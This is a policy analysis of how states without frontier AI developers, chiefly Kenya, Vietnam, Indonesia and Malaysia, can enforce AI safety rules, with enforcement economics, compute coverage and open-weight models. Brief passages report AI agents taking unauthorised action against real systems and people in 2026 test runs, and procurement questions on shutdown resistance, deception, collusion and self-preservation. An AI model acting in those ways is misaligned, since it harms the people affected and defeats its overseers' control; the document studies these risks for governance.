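- system-level risks, such as bias and weak data protection;
- structural risks, such as unemployment, gender inequality and unequal access to AI;
- risks to African values, such as misinformation and the loss of indigenous knowledge.

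An official would struggle to find a place in this list for a model that can help design a pathogen, but the list reflects experience. Okolo and Raji connect its environmental group with pollution from mining in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria, which foreign companies largely caused.

ASEAN's February 2024 guide is more practical, with case studies and a template for assessing risk. It recommends more human control over an AI system as the likelihood and severity of harm increase. A bank in Jakarta could use it to decide whether staff should review automated loan decisions. The guide covers how AI is applied, and it would not help the bank find out what the underlying model can do.

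Chinese programmes might pass on more about frontier risk. China's AI Safety Governance Framework addresses loss of control, and the Chinese government has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The China-based World Internet Conference devotes part of its 2025 publication to preventing major global risks. Contributors included people from Sri Lanka's computer emergency team and a Brazilian federal university. What officials learn will depend on whether the training uses this material or keeps to development, which is easier for both sides to accept.

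Kenya's recent agreements mostly have other aims. In July 2026 it reaffirmed a programme with France that helps young researchers turn their work into businesses and jobs (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya and France Push Africa Forward AI Clusters Across Six Countries*). Its five-year pact with Stanford's Hoover Institution on using data and AI in policy will begin with El Niño monitoring (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution*). Kenya has also talked with OpenAI about a training academy in Nairobi (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya in Talks With OpenAI to Bring First OpenAI Academy*). If officials attended, they might learn a good deal about frontier models, but they would be learning from a company that a frontier-risk law would regulate.

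These are reasonable priorities for a country with droughts, floods and high youth unemployment. They also mean that "AI capacity building" can grow quickly without teaching any official to read a developer's risk assessment. According to Okolo and Raji, an organisation called AI Safety Asia does teach civil servants enough about AI to write policies suited to their own countries.

### Nominal participation or early training?

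Okolo and Raji argue that developing countries too often play only a minor role in international meetings or sign agreements that others have already drafted. They want these countries to help start such efforts, with rotating leadership, regional working groups that can make decisions, and money for travel and local research.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty supports their case, because no African state helped to negotiate it. Schwab and colleagues point out that South Asia, Southeast Asia and mainland East Asia were absent too. Even the five Latin American states among the eleven non-member negotiators (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay) had not signed by July 2025.

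The absence of African states mattered for the treaty's content, but they probably missed little information about frontier risk, since the treaty does not mention weapons or loss of control. Participation is also not always nominal. Okolo, who is Nigerian-American, helped write the 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report.

Others think the practical work matters more than who drafted the agreement. Schwab and colleagues cite practitioners who expect "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually turn into shared assessments, common standards and market expectations that work much like regulation. On this view, a state can build expertise before it has a law. Kenya is the best example, because it went from marking replies to writing tasks within five months, and a future regulator could hire the people who did that work.

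The next joint test should help show which view fits Kenya better. Adan and colleagues recommend that each member lead the work on at least one type of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models for several years. If Kenya got that role and access, its earlier work would look like preparation for them. If it kept supplying tasks and translations for others to run, Okolo and Raji's criticism would be hard to answer. By October 2026, more than a year after the third test, Adan and colleagues had found no later test.

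### Learning from the incidents of 2026

The incidents of July 2026 gave governments unusually direct evidence of the hazard. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed breaches, and the UK AI Security Institute separately recorded nineteen cases, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

There is little evidence that this changed policy in any developing state. The bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria are all older. Colombia's Bill 025 dates from the same month, but it largely repeats a bill that lapsed in June. Kenya's pact with the Hoover Institution came two months after the incidents, and its first topic is weather. There could still have been responses that a survey of AI laws would miss, such as a central bank's instructions to lenders or a warning from a national cybersecurity agency. Officials in those bodies could also act fastest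 on news about models that can break into networks.

According to Schwab and colleagues, researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, expect meaningful international coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where institutions already exist to build on. The July breaches were apparently not serious enough to count as such a crisis. If a worse incident occurs, the network and the UN panel would be obvious places to start, and Kenya would already have staff who know the other institutes.

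A smaller change would also be good evidence that a government had learned something. Brazil's bill would require companies to report serious incidents but leaves the deadline to be set later. Legislators could cite the July breaches when adding a deadline, or extend the duty to incidents during testing.

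## What a state without frontier developers can enforce

A state without frontier developers that passes a law in response to the breaches of July 2026 still has to make a foreign company obey it. The state usually has more power over the companies that use a model than over the one that trained it, so its enforcement tends to work on some kinds of harm and fail on others.

### From breach to remedy

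Suppose Kenya had a law requiring developers to test, before release, whether a model can break into computer networks. An American developer skips the test. A South African software firm then builds a customer-service assistant on the model and sells it to a bank in Nairobi. To enforce the law, a Kenyan regulator would have to do five things:

1. detect the breach;
2. identify who is responsible;
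3. reach that company;
4. impose a cost that matters to it;
5. check that it has fixed the problem.

A missing test can easily go undetected, because the assistant answers customers normally and nobody in Kenya has reason to suspect a problem. Most AI rules do little about this. Of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found, 56 percent don't indicate who would notice a breach. Of the rest, most rely on the regulated company to monitor itself, and only 14 percent name an outside monitor.

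If a bank's AI assistant leaks customers' data, the fault could lie in the bank's settings, the software firm's code or the model. Vietnam's AI law partly addresses this for high-risk systems. Under Article 29, an organisation that deploys such a system must compensate the victim even if it followed the rules, so the victim doesn't have to work out who was at fault. The organisation can then ask the provider or developer to repay it. But repayment is subject to any agreement between the parties, according to the translation on the Vietnamese government's news portal, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A contract clause could therefore leave a hospital in Hanoi paying for a flaw in an American model.

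The American developer in the Kenyan example may have no office, staff or bank account in the country, and American courts are generally reluctant to collect fines for foreign governments. Kenya could threaten to shut the developer out of its market, but the company might earn so little there that it would rather leave. Kenyan businesses that had come to rely on the model would then suffer much of the harm.

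The last step, confirming compliance, is a problem even when the developer cooperates. To confirm a developer's report that it has run the test and retrained the model, the regulator would need access to the model and people able to test it. It would also have to repeat the work whenever the developer released an update.

### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

The bluntest way for a state to act against a foreign company is to block its service. Indonesia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, on 10 January 2026, after people used it on the social network X to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Malaysia blocked it a day later.

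Neither country needed an AI law. Both already had strict rules against online pornography (Fortune, 2026). Indonesia Window's *Indonesian government suspends access to Grok App* cites Article 9 of a 2020 ministerial regulation on private operators of electronic systems as Indonesia's legal basis. According to ANTARA, Indonesia's state news agency, the regulation gives the government broad authority to restrict platforms that fail to moderate prohibited content. The ministry also summoned X to explain Grok's effects and present technical measures against further misuse.

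Malaysia's communications regulator had sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding safeguards against content that could break Malaysian law, including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act. In its replies, X relied mainly on users to report offending images. The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026) reports that the regulator found this insufficient because it did not address risks from "the design and operation of the AI tool". The regulator had thus used an ordinary communications law to ask a foreign company to change how its AI worked.

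X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, before either block. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after 12 days. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that X had met officials and confirmed that the required safeguards were in place.

Indonesia's block lasted about three weeks, according to Business Today (2026). X Corp then sent the ministry a letter that listed stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for handling incidents. ANTARA describes these measures as planned improvements, while VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* reports that X said it had already taken them. The ministry restored access conditionally, promised to keep checking and threatened to block Grok again if it found violations.

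The blocks seem to have worked reasonably well. Within weeks, two governments with no frontier developers of their own got written or spoken commitments from Grok's developer. It is hard to know how much the blocks contributed, because Grok was under scrutiny in many countries at the time. Reopening access was the weakest step, because both governments relied largely on the company's word.

### Why hidden capabilities are harder

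Sexual images of real people are easy to detect without a laboratory or the model's weights. Victims complain, journalists publish examples, and after the company announces a fix, an official with an ordinary account can test it by typing the same request.

A model that can help someone make a pathogen may look normal to almost all its users. Finding the capability takes biologists as well as AI specialists, and they may have to keep their results secret. There may be no victim, and so no complaint, until someone uses the model in an attack.

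A block also does less good in that case. While Grok was unavailable in Indonesia, most Indonesians could not use it to make new images, though some could probably get around the restriction. But if Indonesia blocked a model that helps with pathogens, an attacker in another country could still use it, and the disease could still reach Jakarta. A block would do even less against a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

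Lawmakers already favour rules about what they can see. Of the prohibitions in the mapping, 90 concern a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. Schwab and colleagues found about half of the prohibitions on uses in binding law, but only a fifth of those on capabilities. But a regulator can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has broken it, whereas a developer can test for a capability before release.

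### A representative, a contract or a licence

Article 14 of Vietnam's AI law requires a foreign provider of a high-risk system to have a legal contact point in the country. If the system needs mandatory certification, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. These requirements give officials somebody to send an order to, and perhaps some assets to seize.

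The requirement depends on how people use the system, so the developer of a general chatbot might not need a contact point. Officials would also have trouble examining the model's internals, because the law lets providers account for their systems without disclosing source code, detailed algorithms or parameters. Article 28 is stronger, because it obliges companies under inspection to hand over technical files, logs and training data. But a local representative can only pass such a request to headquarters, which may refuse.

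Article 16 requires important AI applications in essential sectors, on a list that the prime minister will issue, to run on Vietnam's national AI infrastructure. Inspectors could then at least get access to the machines. A developer that never lets its weights leave its own data centres could not comply, so the rule would probably push these sectors towards open or Vietnamese models, whether or not those were safer.

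Public procurement avoids much of this difficulty, because suppliers must accept a government's conditions to win its contracts. Japan's 2026 guideline has ministries check generative AI before using it and again after major model updates. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to ask whether a system can be shut down without resistance, and whether it shows deception, collusion or self-preservation. These questions are about loss of control, and a health ministry in Nairobi could include them in its next tender without waiting for an AI law.

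The ministry would still need someone who could judge the answers. It would also have little influence over a developer for whom the contract was tiny. A practitioner cited by Schwab and colleagues argues that if several sizeable economies aligned their requirements, they could change developers' incentives.

**Bank and telecoms supervisors** have power because companies need their licences. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates tells banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A bank can write that demand into its contract with the supplier, which may then need information from the developer. Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of the 21 provisions they found in financial guidance as enforceable in practice. Four provisions in their sample of sectoral rules call for an evaluation of the model itself, but none of those is enforceable. Telecoms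 regulators can order licensed network operators to block a service. Blocking works best on the visible harms described above.

**Incident reporting** helps with detection. For a reporting duty to work, a company has to know whom to tell, what to report, how soon, and what happens if it fails to report. Only three of the 27 reporting provisions in the mapping specify both a deadline and a consequence.

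A cheaper approach is to add AI incidents to an existing reporting channel. Organisations in India report certain events to the country's cyber emergency team within six hours, and these events include attacks in which AI helps exploit software flaws. The reports come from victims, so India does not depend on a foreign developer to admit a problem. But a channel built for cyberattacks will miss a dangerous model that has not yet been used in an attack.

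A state could also rely on the EU to act against a developer. According to Schwab and colleagues, Iradukunda suggests that governments keep a database of serious incidents, classify them using the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice, and share the database with the AI Office, which could then use its powers over the developer. Iradukunda also warns that the richer partner tends to set the agenda in such arrangements. The Office would not have to investigate a case just because Kenya had sent it.

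### What Kenya's fine would deter

Kenya's AI bill, which had its first reading in April 2026, sets a maximum fine of 5 million shillings, or about $38,000. An official digest, Parliament of Kenya's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), lists the offences that carry this fine, which include deploying a high-risk system without the required risk assessment, operating a system in the "unacceptable risk" category, and using someone's likeness without consent in a way that is likely to cause harm. Failing to disclose required information or obstructing the AI Commissioner carries a fine of up to 1 million shillings.

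A simple way to estimate deterrence is to multiply the fine by the chance of detection. No reliable public figure exists for the cost of a serious model evaluation, so suppose it takes several specialists and a lot of computing time and costs $500,000. If the regulator has a 10 percent chance of discovering that a developer skipped it, a $38,000 fine amounts to an expected penalty of $3,800. A company that cared only about money would skip the evaluation even if it were certain to be caught, because the fine is far less than the cost of the evaluation.

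If the chance of detection were 10 percent, the fine would have to be at least $5 million to make skipping unprofitable, which is about 130 times the Kenyan maximum. The EU's ceiling is 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion. With a fine that large, a chance of detection of about one in 1,200 would be enough.

A foreign developer that skipped an evaluation might not commit an offence under the Kenyan bill. The bill requires both providers and deployers to assess high-risk systems, but the matching offence is deploying such a system without an assessment. That would clearly apply to a Nairobi hospital that used an unassessed diagnostic tool built on an American model. It might apply to the model's developer if the developer itself ran a high-risk service in Kenya, but probably not if it only trained the model in California and sold access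 to it.

*Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), an alert from the accounting firm EY, points out that the bill leaves the detailed scope of "high-risk" to later regulations. The Commissioner would classify systems by risk and could perhaps put a model known to help with weapons in the unacceptable category, which would make operating it in Kenya an offence. But the Commissioner would first need evidence that the model can help with weapons, and nothing in the bill suggests that Kenya could produce that evidence.

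Besides the fine, the more serious offences carry up to two years in prison, and directors who knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence can also be guilty. The risk of prison could worry a manager who lives in Nairobi or often travels there, but would hardly worry one who stays in San Francisco. The Commissioner could also issue enforcement notices and impose fines, for which the digest gives no separate maximum.

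Blocking a developer's service would raise the cost of a violation. If the developer earned $12 million a year in Kenya, a three-week block would cost it about $690,000, or about $730,000 with the maximum fine. That threat would justify spending $500,000 on a safeguard against a visible harm that the regulator was certain to notice. With a 10 percent chance of detection, as might apply to a hidden capability, it would justify spending at most about $73,000.

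Small penalties can still enforce cheap duties. If the developer has already evaluated the model for the EU, sending Kenya a copy of the results might cost $2,000. If failing to send them carried the higher maximum fine, the expected penalty would be $3,800, enough to make sending them worthwhile. But the bill sets the lower maximum for disclosure offences, which makes the expected penalty less than $800. Anyone redrafting the bill to cover frontier models could therefore do more by raising that fine than by adding a duty to run new tests.

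### How much AI policy is enforceable

Kenya's difficulty is common. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions and found an average score of about 35 out of 100. Researchers for each one answered up to 382 questions about government policy, the work of civil society groups and harmful uses of AI by the state, and a separate team reviewed their evidence. Policy counts for 60 percent of the score, civil society for 10 percent and wider conditions such as the rule of law for 30 percent, with a deduction for credible evidence that the government itself uses unacceptably risky AI.

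The Index covers subjects like gender equality, labour rights and environmental impact, but does not measure frontier risk separately. Its evidence ends on 30 September 2025, before Vietnam passed its AI law and Kenya published its bill. It is still the broadest available evidence on whether governments carry out their AI policies.

Of the cases where a policy covered one of the Index's subjects, 22 percent in the Global South and 58 percent in the North involved a binding instrument. A case is one subject in one country, so these are not shares of countries. The EU accounts for much of the difference, because the researchers credited the AI Act and other EU laws separately to each of the 21 member states they assessed. The Act alone produced 51 of the 76 gains in binding coverage since the previous edition, although some of its rules do not apply yet. The "Global South" includes China, Singapore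 and Saudi Arabia, so the average for the poorest states could be quite different.

Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 45 percent of cases in the Global South, compared with 55 percent worldwide. These figures greatly overstate enforcement, because a workshop for civil servants counts as implementation. Worldwide, 70 countries had implemented a policy through courses or workshops, while only 28 had independent oversight bodies and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation. Anti-money-laundering reviews have found a similar gap between passing rules and getting results. Only 26 percent of countries had a framework for fair and accountable public procurement of AI, so most governments have not yet used procurement rules, one of the easier tools available to them.

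Testing institutes have the staff that some regulators lack, but they usually cannot act on what they find. Of the public AI evaluators that Schwab and colleagues sampled, only the EU's AI Office can. The UK's AI Security Institute runs some of the most advanced tests of frontier models, which companies submit voluntarily. If it found a dangerous capability, it could warn the company and publish the result, but it could not order the company to change anything.

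Schwab and colleagues identified 31 bodies that governments had created specifically for AI. Four have enforcement powers: the AI Office, two authorities in the United Arab Emirates and Kenya's AI Commissioner, whose post exists only in the bill. The researchers attribute the gap between testing and enforcement to legal mandates, which a state could change by itself. That is probably right for Britain or Japan, but most developing states also lack the tests, so the power to act on test results would be of little use to them.

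The two functions don't have to be in the same office. A law could let a telecoms regulator restrict a service on the basis of an institute's findings, including a foreign institute's. This would be cheaper than creating an agency to do both, and it would use powers that already work.

### Leicht's case for governing deployment

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht tells AI safety advocates working outside the United States and China that states without frontier developers should mostly stop trying to influence how companies build models. He argues that when a foreign rule becomes burdensome, a developer can use its own economic weight and ask the US government for help. Foreign regulation of technology used to work because officials could build it up quietly before politicians took much notice, but AI is now too prominent for that.

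He also thinks the attempt does harm. It lets American opponents dismiss safety measures as "European-style", and governments elsewhere use up scarce influence in Washington on something that benefits the whole world. Advocates who ask for this lose credibility on subjects where they could be useful, and there are too few of them to do everything.

Leicht wants them to help their countries cope with AI once it arrives. Criminals may attack countries outside the two AI powers early, because those countries' governments are less prepared. A government that cannot regulate the models would have to pay for defences, some of which would also help other countries. Leicht also wants more attention to lost jobs and tax revenue, and to conflicts that new technology could set off. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier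 AI to their governments and economies.

Most of these states' rules already apply to deployment, as he recommends, but they cannot remove a dangerous capability from a model. A bank in Lagos that secures its own systems still cannot stop someone else from using the same model to attack a hospital.

Leicht also wrote before the EU could enforce its rules on frontier models. He acknowledged that the safety chapter of the Code of Practice was an effective way to implement those rules, but doubted that the EU could enforce anything costly. The AI Office has since demanded information from developers but has not yet fined any, so his prediction remains untested.

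His argument is weaker when a state requests only documents that a developer has already written for the EU, because such a request would be an odd reason for a trade dispute. His examples also fit rich countries better than poor ones, since he has in mind European and East Asian states that are rearming and could invest in defensive technology. Kenya could not invest on the same scale, but it could fix known weaknesses in hospital networks and expand its cyber emergency team.

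### Building, sharing or borrowing expertise

A developing state that still wants to know what frontier models can do has three main ways to find out.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National regulator | It knows local law, languages and institutions, and can use national powers | Each country pays for the same specialists, who are hard to hire and keep |
| Pooled regional body | Members share the cost and negotiate with developers together | Members must agree on priorities, and each still needs powers at home |
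| Foreign evaluations | They are available soonest and cost the least | Others choose the tests and may not share the results |

Testing is well suited to pooling because it costs about the same no matter how many countries use the result. If a capable team costs $3 million a year, ten countries could each pay $300,000. Pooling could also make penalties more credible. Suppose the team raised the chance of detection from 10 to 50 percent, and all ten countries imposed Kenya's maximum fine based on the same evidence. The expected penalty would rise from $3,800 to $190,000. That is still less than the assumed cost of an evaluation, but the ten governments could also jointly threaten to block the service.

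Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists sharing sovereignty with other countries as one of four ways to gain more control over AI. Adams and colleagues want Southern countries to cooperate so they can negotiate global standards instead of importing them. Such cooperation is difficult. Leicht hopes for a much bigger project, in which countries outside the United States and China would build frontier models together, but he thinks it probably won't happen, according to the summary of his June 2026 interview with Tom Reed. A shared testing team would cost a tiny fraction of what that project would, and the African Union or ASEAN could start one with a few people.

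A new evaluation team in Addis Ababa or Jakarta would still need access to the models. Even well-known independent evaluators such as METR depend on developers' voluntary cooperation, and evaluators report that they sometimes get only days to work. The new team would probably get less access, at least until it could offer or withhold something that developers wanted.

Foreign evaluations are therefore the most realistic starting point for severe risks. Vietnam's law already encourages international cooperation on recognising conformity assessments. A government could accept results from the EU or a respected institute and test only what outsiders are likely to miss, such as safeguards in local languages. It would then depend on a foreign government that might stop the tests or keep the worst findings secret. A regional team could reduce this dependence by comparing evaluations from several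 countries, even before it could run many of its own.

### What the same staff could do instead

Kenya's bill would make the AI Commissioner responsible for classifying systems, keeping a public register, investigating complaints, running supervised trials, and teaching the public about AI in schools and county centres. Kenya's data protection regulator has had about a quarter of the resources it said it needed. If the Commissioner began with ten technical staff and put three of them on frontier models, seven would be left for all the other work.

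Adams and colleagues found credible evidence of unacceptably risky government uses of AI in 35 countries, including Kenya. More than half involved mass biometric surveillance. A Kenyan regulator could inspect such a system, question the officials who run it and perhaps stop it, although challenging its own government might be harder than writing to a company in California. Three people without access to a frontier model could do little more than read what its developer had published.

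Where the staff should go therefore depends on both how severe a risk is and how much a few more people could reduce it. Suppose a frontier disaster would do a thousand times as much damage as a year of unlawful surveillance. If three Kenyan officials could lower the chance of that disaster by one in a million, their work would prevent the equivalent of a thousandth of a year of surveillance. They could easily do more good by shutting down one unlawful camera network a few weeks early.

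Some work helps with both kinds of harm. Staff in a cyber emergency team deal with ordinary fraud most days and would be among the first to respond if a frontier model attacked a bank. Better procurement contracts would protect patients from a faulty diagnostic tool and give the health ministry a right to information about the underlying model. Beyond that, one official who followed the AI Office's decisions and knew whom to call there might be enough for many countries.

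A state that hosts very large data centres has more ways to enforce safety conditions. If a company trained or ran a frontier model there, the state could send inspectors to the site and make electricity, land or an operating licence depend on those conditions. It would have good reason to employ several specialists of its own.

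## How much global coverage more national laws would add

Most states that adopt AI laws have no very large data centres, so a new law in one of them may do little to control frontier risk. Counting the countries with AI laws obscures this because it gives Peru the same weight as the United States. A better measure is global coverage, the share of frontier development or use that is subject to an enforceable safety duty. Development and use happen in different places, so a single number can't describe coverage of both.

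### Three measures of coverage

- **Developers:** the share of frontier developers that some authority, anywhere, can compel to test their models or manage the risks.
- **Computing power:** the share of the chips able to train or run frontier models that are in places where an authority can enforce a safety duty on their use.
- **Users:** the share of people using frontier models who live where an authority can act against an unsafe model or service.

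Many more states can pass AI laws without covering many more frontier developers. Suppose the world has six such developers. One state, home to four of them, and one large market both enforce safety duties, which together reach five of the six. The sixth is based elsewhere and sells nothing in either place. If fifty other states then pass AI laws, their regulators can block a harmful service or inspect a hospital's software, but they can't make a foreign developer run a test.

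| Measure (all numbers invented) | Before the fifty laws | After |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with an AI law, out of 193 | 2 (1%) | 52 (27%) |
| Developers under an enforceable duty | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Computing power under an enforceable duty | 78% | 82% |
| Users protected | 350 million (35%) | 650 million (65%) |

The 300 million newly protected users benefit because their governments can now act against a chatbot that makes sexual images of them. But they are no safer if someone abroad uses the sixth developer's model to design a pathogen. The benefit also depends on working regulators. If only ten of the fifty states funded a regulator, and those ten had 60 million users combined, the share of users protected would rise to just 41 percent.

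The bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria would probably have much the same effect as the fifty invented laws. Most of the frontier developers they could reach already have stronger duties under EU law. The bills would raise developer coverage only if they covered a company that avoided Europe and California but sought customers in Brazil or Nigeria. They might also preserve some duties if the EU repealed its systemic-risk tier, since a developer with customers in Brazil could still have to carry out a risk assessment there.

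### Where the computing power is

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, made the first map of the AI chips that anyone can rent from the big cloud companies. In October 2023 they listed the cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) of three American and three Chinese providers and checked which ones offered AI chips. Only 39 countries and territories had a cloud region, and 30 of those had one with AI chips.

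"Compute North vs. Compute South" groups countries by the chips they have. The "Compute North" has chips good enough for training, the "Compute South" has older chips better suited to running finished models, and the rest of the world is a "Compute Desert". China and India were the only developing countries where customers could rent the A100, a training chip from 2020. Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Peru and South Africa offered only a chip from 2017.

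Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu later extended their census to nine providers with about 70 percent of the world market, as they explain in *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"). ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suited to training. Brazil was the only host in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The first census had included Argentina, Chile and Peru, so the later one may have used a stricter definition of an AI chip.

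These censuses count places, so a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. Estimates of computing power itself, including two from the research group Epoch AI, look very different. *AI supercomputers performance share by country* covers large clusters as of May 2025. *Geopolitics of AI* gives October 2026 estimates of where AI chips have gone since 2022, based on customs records and domestic production.

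| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehdonvirta and colleagues, 2023 | Cloud regions with AI chips | 22% | 27% | 51% |
| ITPro, on the later census | Cloud regions with AI chips | 20% | 17% | 64% |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | Performance of large clusters | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Computing power of chips since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |

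Two countries have more than four-fifths of the total computing power. If the other 191 members of the United Nations shared the remaining 18 percent equally, a new law in one of them would cover less than 0.1 percent of the total. The actual split is very uneven, so a law in the United Arab Emirates would cover far more than that, and a law in most African states would cover almost nothing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will come to hold around 11 percent.

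Counting data centres is no better a way to measure coverage than counting laws. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) lists 64 data centres in South Africa, 14 in Morocco and 13 in Egypt, but the later Oxford census found no rentable AI chips in Morocco or Egypt.

### Who controls a data centre

A government does not necessarily control what happens inside a data centre on its territory. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish between where the chips are, which country's companies own the data centre, and which country's companies supplied the chips. A state can be strong on one of these and weak on the others.

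*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) found the same split across the whole industry. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the nine is located in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies are linked to one position, while Vietnam hosts four, including chip packaging and testing. Neither being a company's home country nor hosting an activity gives a government control by itself.

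Ownership of AI computing power is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) point out that a Microsoft data centre in Kenya would still be largely foreign-run and that Kenya would not automatically control the models trained there. They still think hosting helps, because a company that has invested in a country is easier to inspect and bargain with than one serving it from another continent.

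Customers can also use the chips from anywhere, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes. A cluster in Johannesburg might train a model for a company in Paris. South Africa could inspect the building, France could question the customer, and the United States could put conditions on an American operator. The computing-power measure therefore depends on the laws of several states, and a second law covering the same chips adds less than the first.

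### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without the developer's permission. The developer can't see what people ask it and can't update or switch off their copies. A skilled user can also retrain a copy to answer requests that the original refused.

Running a model takes much less hardware than training one. At two bytes per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up about 64 gigabytes and fits on a single H100, a common AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model 90 times as large, stored at one byte per weight, would need at least 36 of these chips, which would fit in five ordinary AI servers. By comparison, Phillips-Robins and colleagues put OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about 100,000 newer chips in December 2025.

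Smaller models are also improving. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion weights, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, although Grok 4 is nearly 90 times as large. This suggests that abilities that once needed a large data centre can later run on computers that fit in an office. However, the result covers only some benchmarks and doesn't show that the small model could help with a weapon.

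A safety duty on open-weight models is mostly useful before release. If the developer's home state or the EU requires it to test a model first, and the developer decides not to publish a dangerous one, everyone benefits. Once the weights are public, a law in Ghana or Peru could require local cloud companies to refuse certain customers, but a regulator is unlikely to find five servers in a private building. Having the same law in all 193 states would not help much either, because a criminal group could break it anywhere.

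### Would developers move to escape the rules?

A company might train its models in a country without frontier-risk rules, as some companies book their profits in tax havens. This is plausible because users don't care where a model was trained. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that location matters much less for training than for inference (answering users' requests), which is faster when done close to users.

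Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries and found that how quickly it could start running mattered more than electricity prices, taxes or tariffs. In the United States, a year's delay would cost about $550 million over the life of the project, or roughly $1.5 million a day. The $500,000 assumed earlier for a serious model evaluation equals about eight hours of delay, so it would make no sense for a company to avoid the evaluation by moving to a country where data centres take longer to get running. A rule that delayed a new model for several months could give companies a stronger reason to move.

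Few countries can bring a data centre online faster than the United States. In the model, the typical time from approval to running chips is 22 months in the Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. Much of West and Central Africa has daily blackouts. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) argued that countries in the Global South matter for catastrophic risk partly because they could host such data centres. It used a minimum of about 10 megawatts for training the most capable models, which is now much too low. The Abilene site was already running more than 200 megawatts of AI computing in late 2025, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues no longer consider 100 megawatts enough for frontier training.

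**Chips.** A developer would need American export licences for most destinations, and the conditions on those licences could follow it abroad.

Staffing is a smaller obstacle than it seems. Researchers in California can start and watch a training run abroad, so the host country mainly needs builders, electricians and engineers. Staffing would be harder if the company also wanted to move its headquarters, because it would have to persuade its researchers to relocate.

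Moving its chips abroad would not free a company from its main legal duties. EU rules would still apply to any model sold there, and California's would still apply to the developer. To escape both, a company would probably have to leave California and give up its European customers. The American government might also object to the move. Brookings warns that foreign hosts could gain leverage over the United States, use their own laws to demand data, or fail to stop the theft of a model's weights.

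On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate of a nineteenfold rise in the price of war insurance in the region. In their ranking, the Emirates would fall from first to sixth place if the war delayed construction by a year and raised other costs.

American companies are building AI infrastructure in the Gulf. Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to it in the Emirates, and xAI has announced a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* reported in spring 2026 that all of this was still under construction. Brookings lists the Gulf's attractions as cheap energy, quick permits, permissive siting rules, and local investors' money. It also describes growing opposition to data centres in American towns and states. Rules on land and electricity therefore seem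 more likely than rules on model testing to push data centres abroad.

No frontier developer is publicly known to have moved a training run to escape a safety rule, but the public data might not reveal such a move. In the analyst Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch AI's figures, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. But the chart assigns each model to the countries associated with it, which may not be where the chips were, so an American model trained in Abu Dhabi could still appear as American.

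Companies go to great lengths to get around rules that cost them more than testing requirements do. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Export controls deny Chinese companies chips worth billions, whereas a testing requirement costs a frontier developer very little. If safety rules became much stricter, developers would have more incentive to move.

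### Are a few states enough?

One view is that rules in the United States and China, along with a large market such as the EU, would be sufficient. It rests on four premises:

- Frontier training will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power.
- Only a few companies will be able to afford it.
- The states with power over those companies will use it.
- Safeguards will reach other countries as part of the model.

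Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, makes the best case for the first two. He expects that regulation could focus on five to ten companies, and notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, fewer than for the equipment used to make nuclear material. He also says his argument would be weaker if algorithms became much more efficient or if training runs could be spread over many sites.

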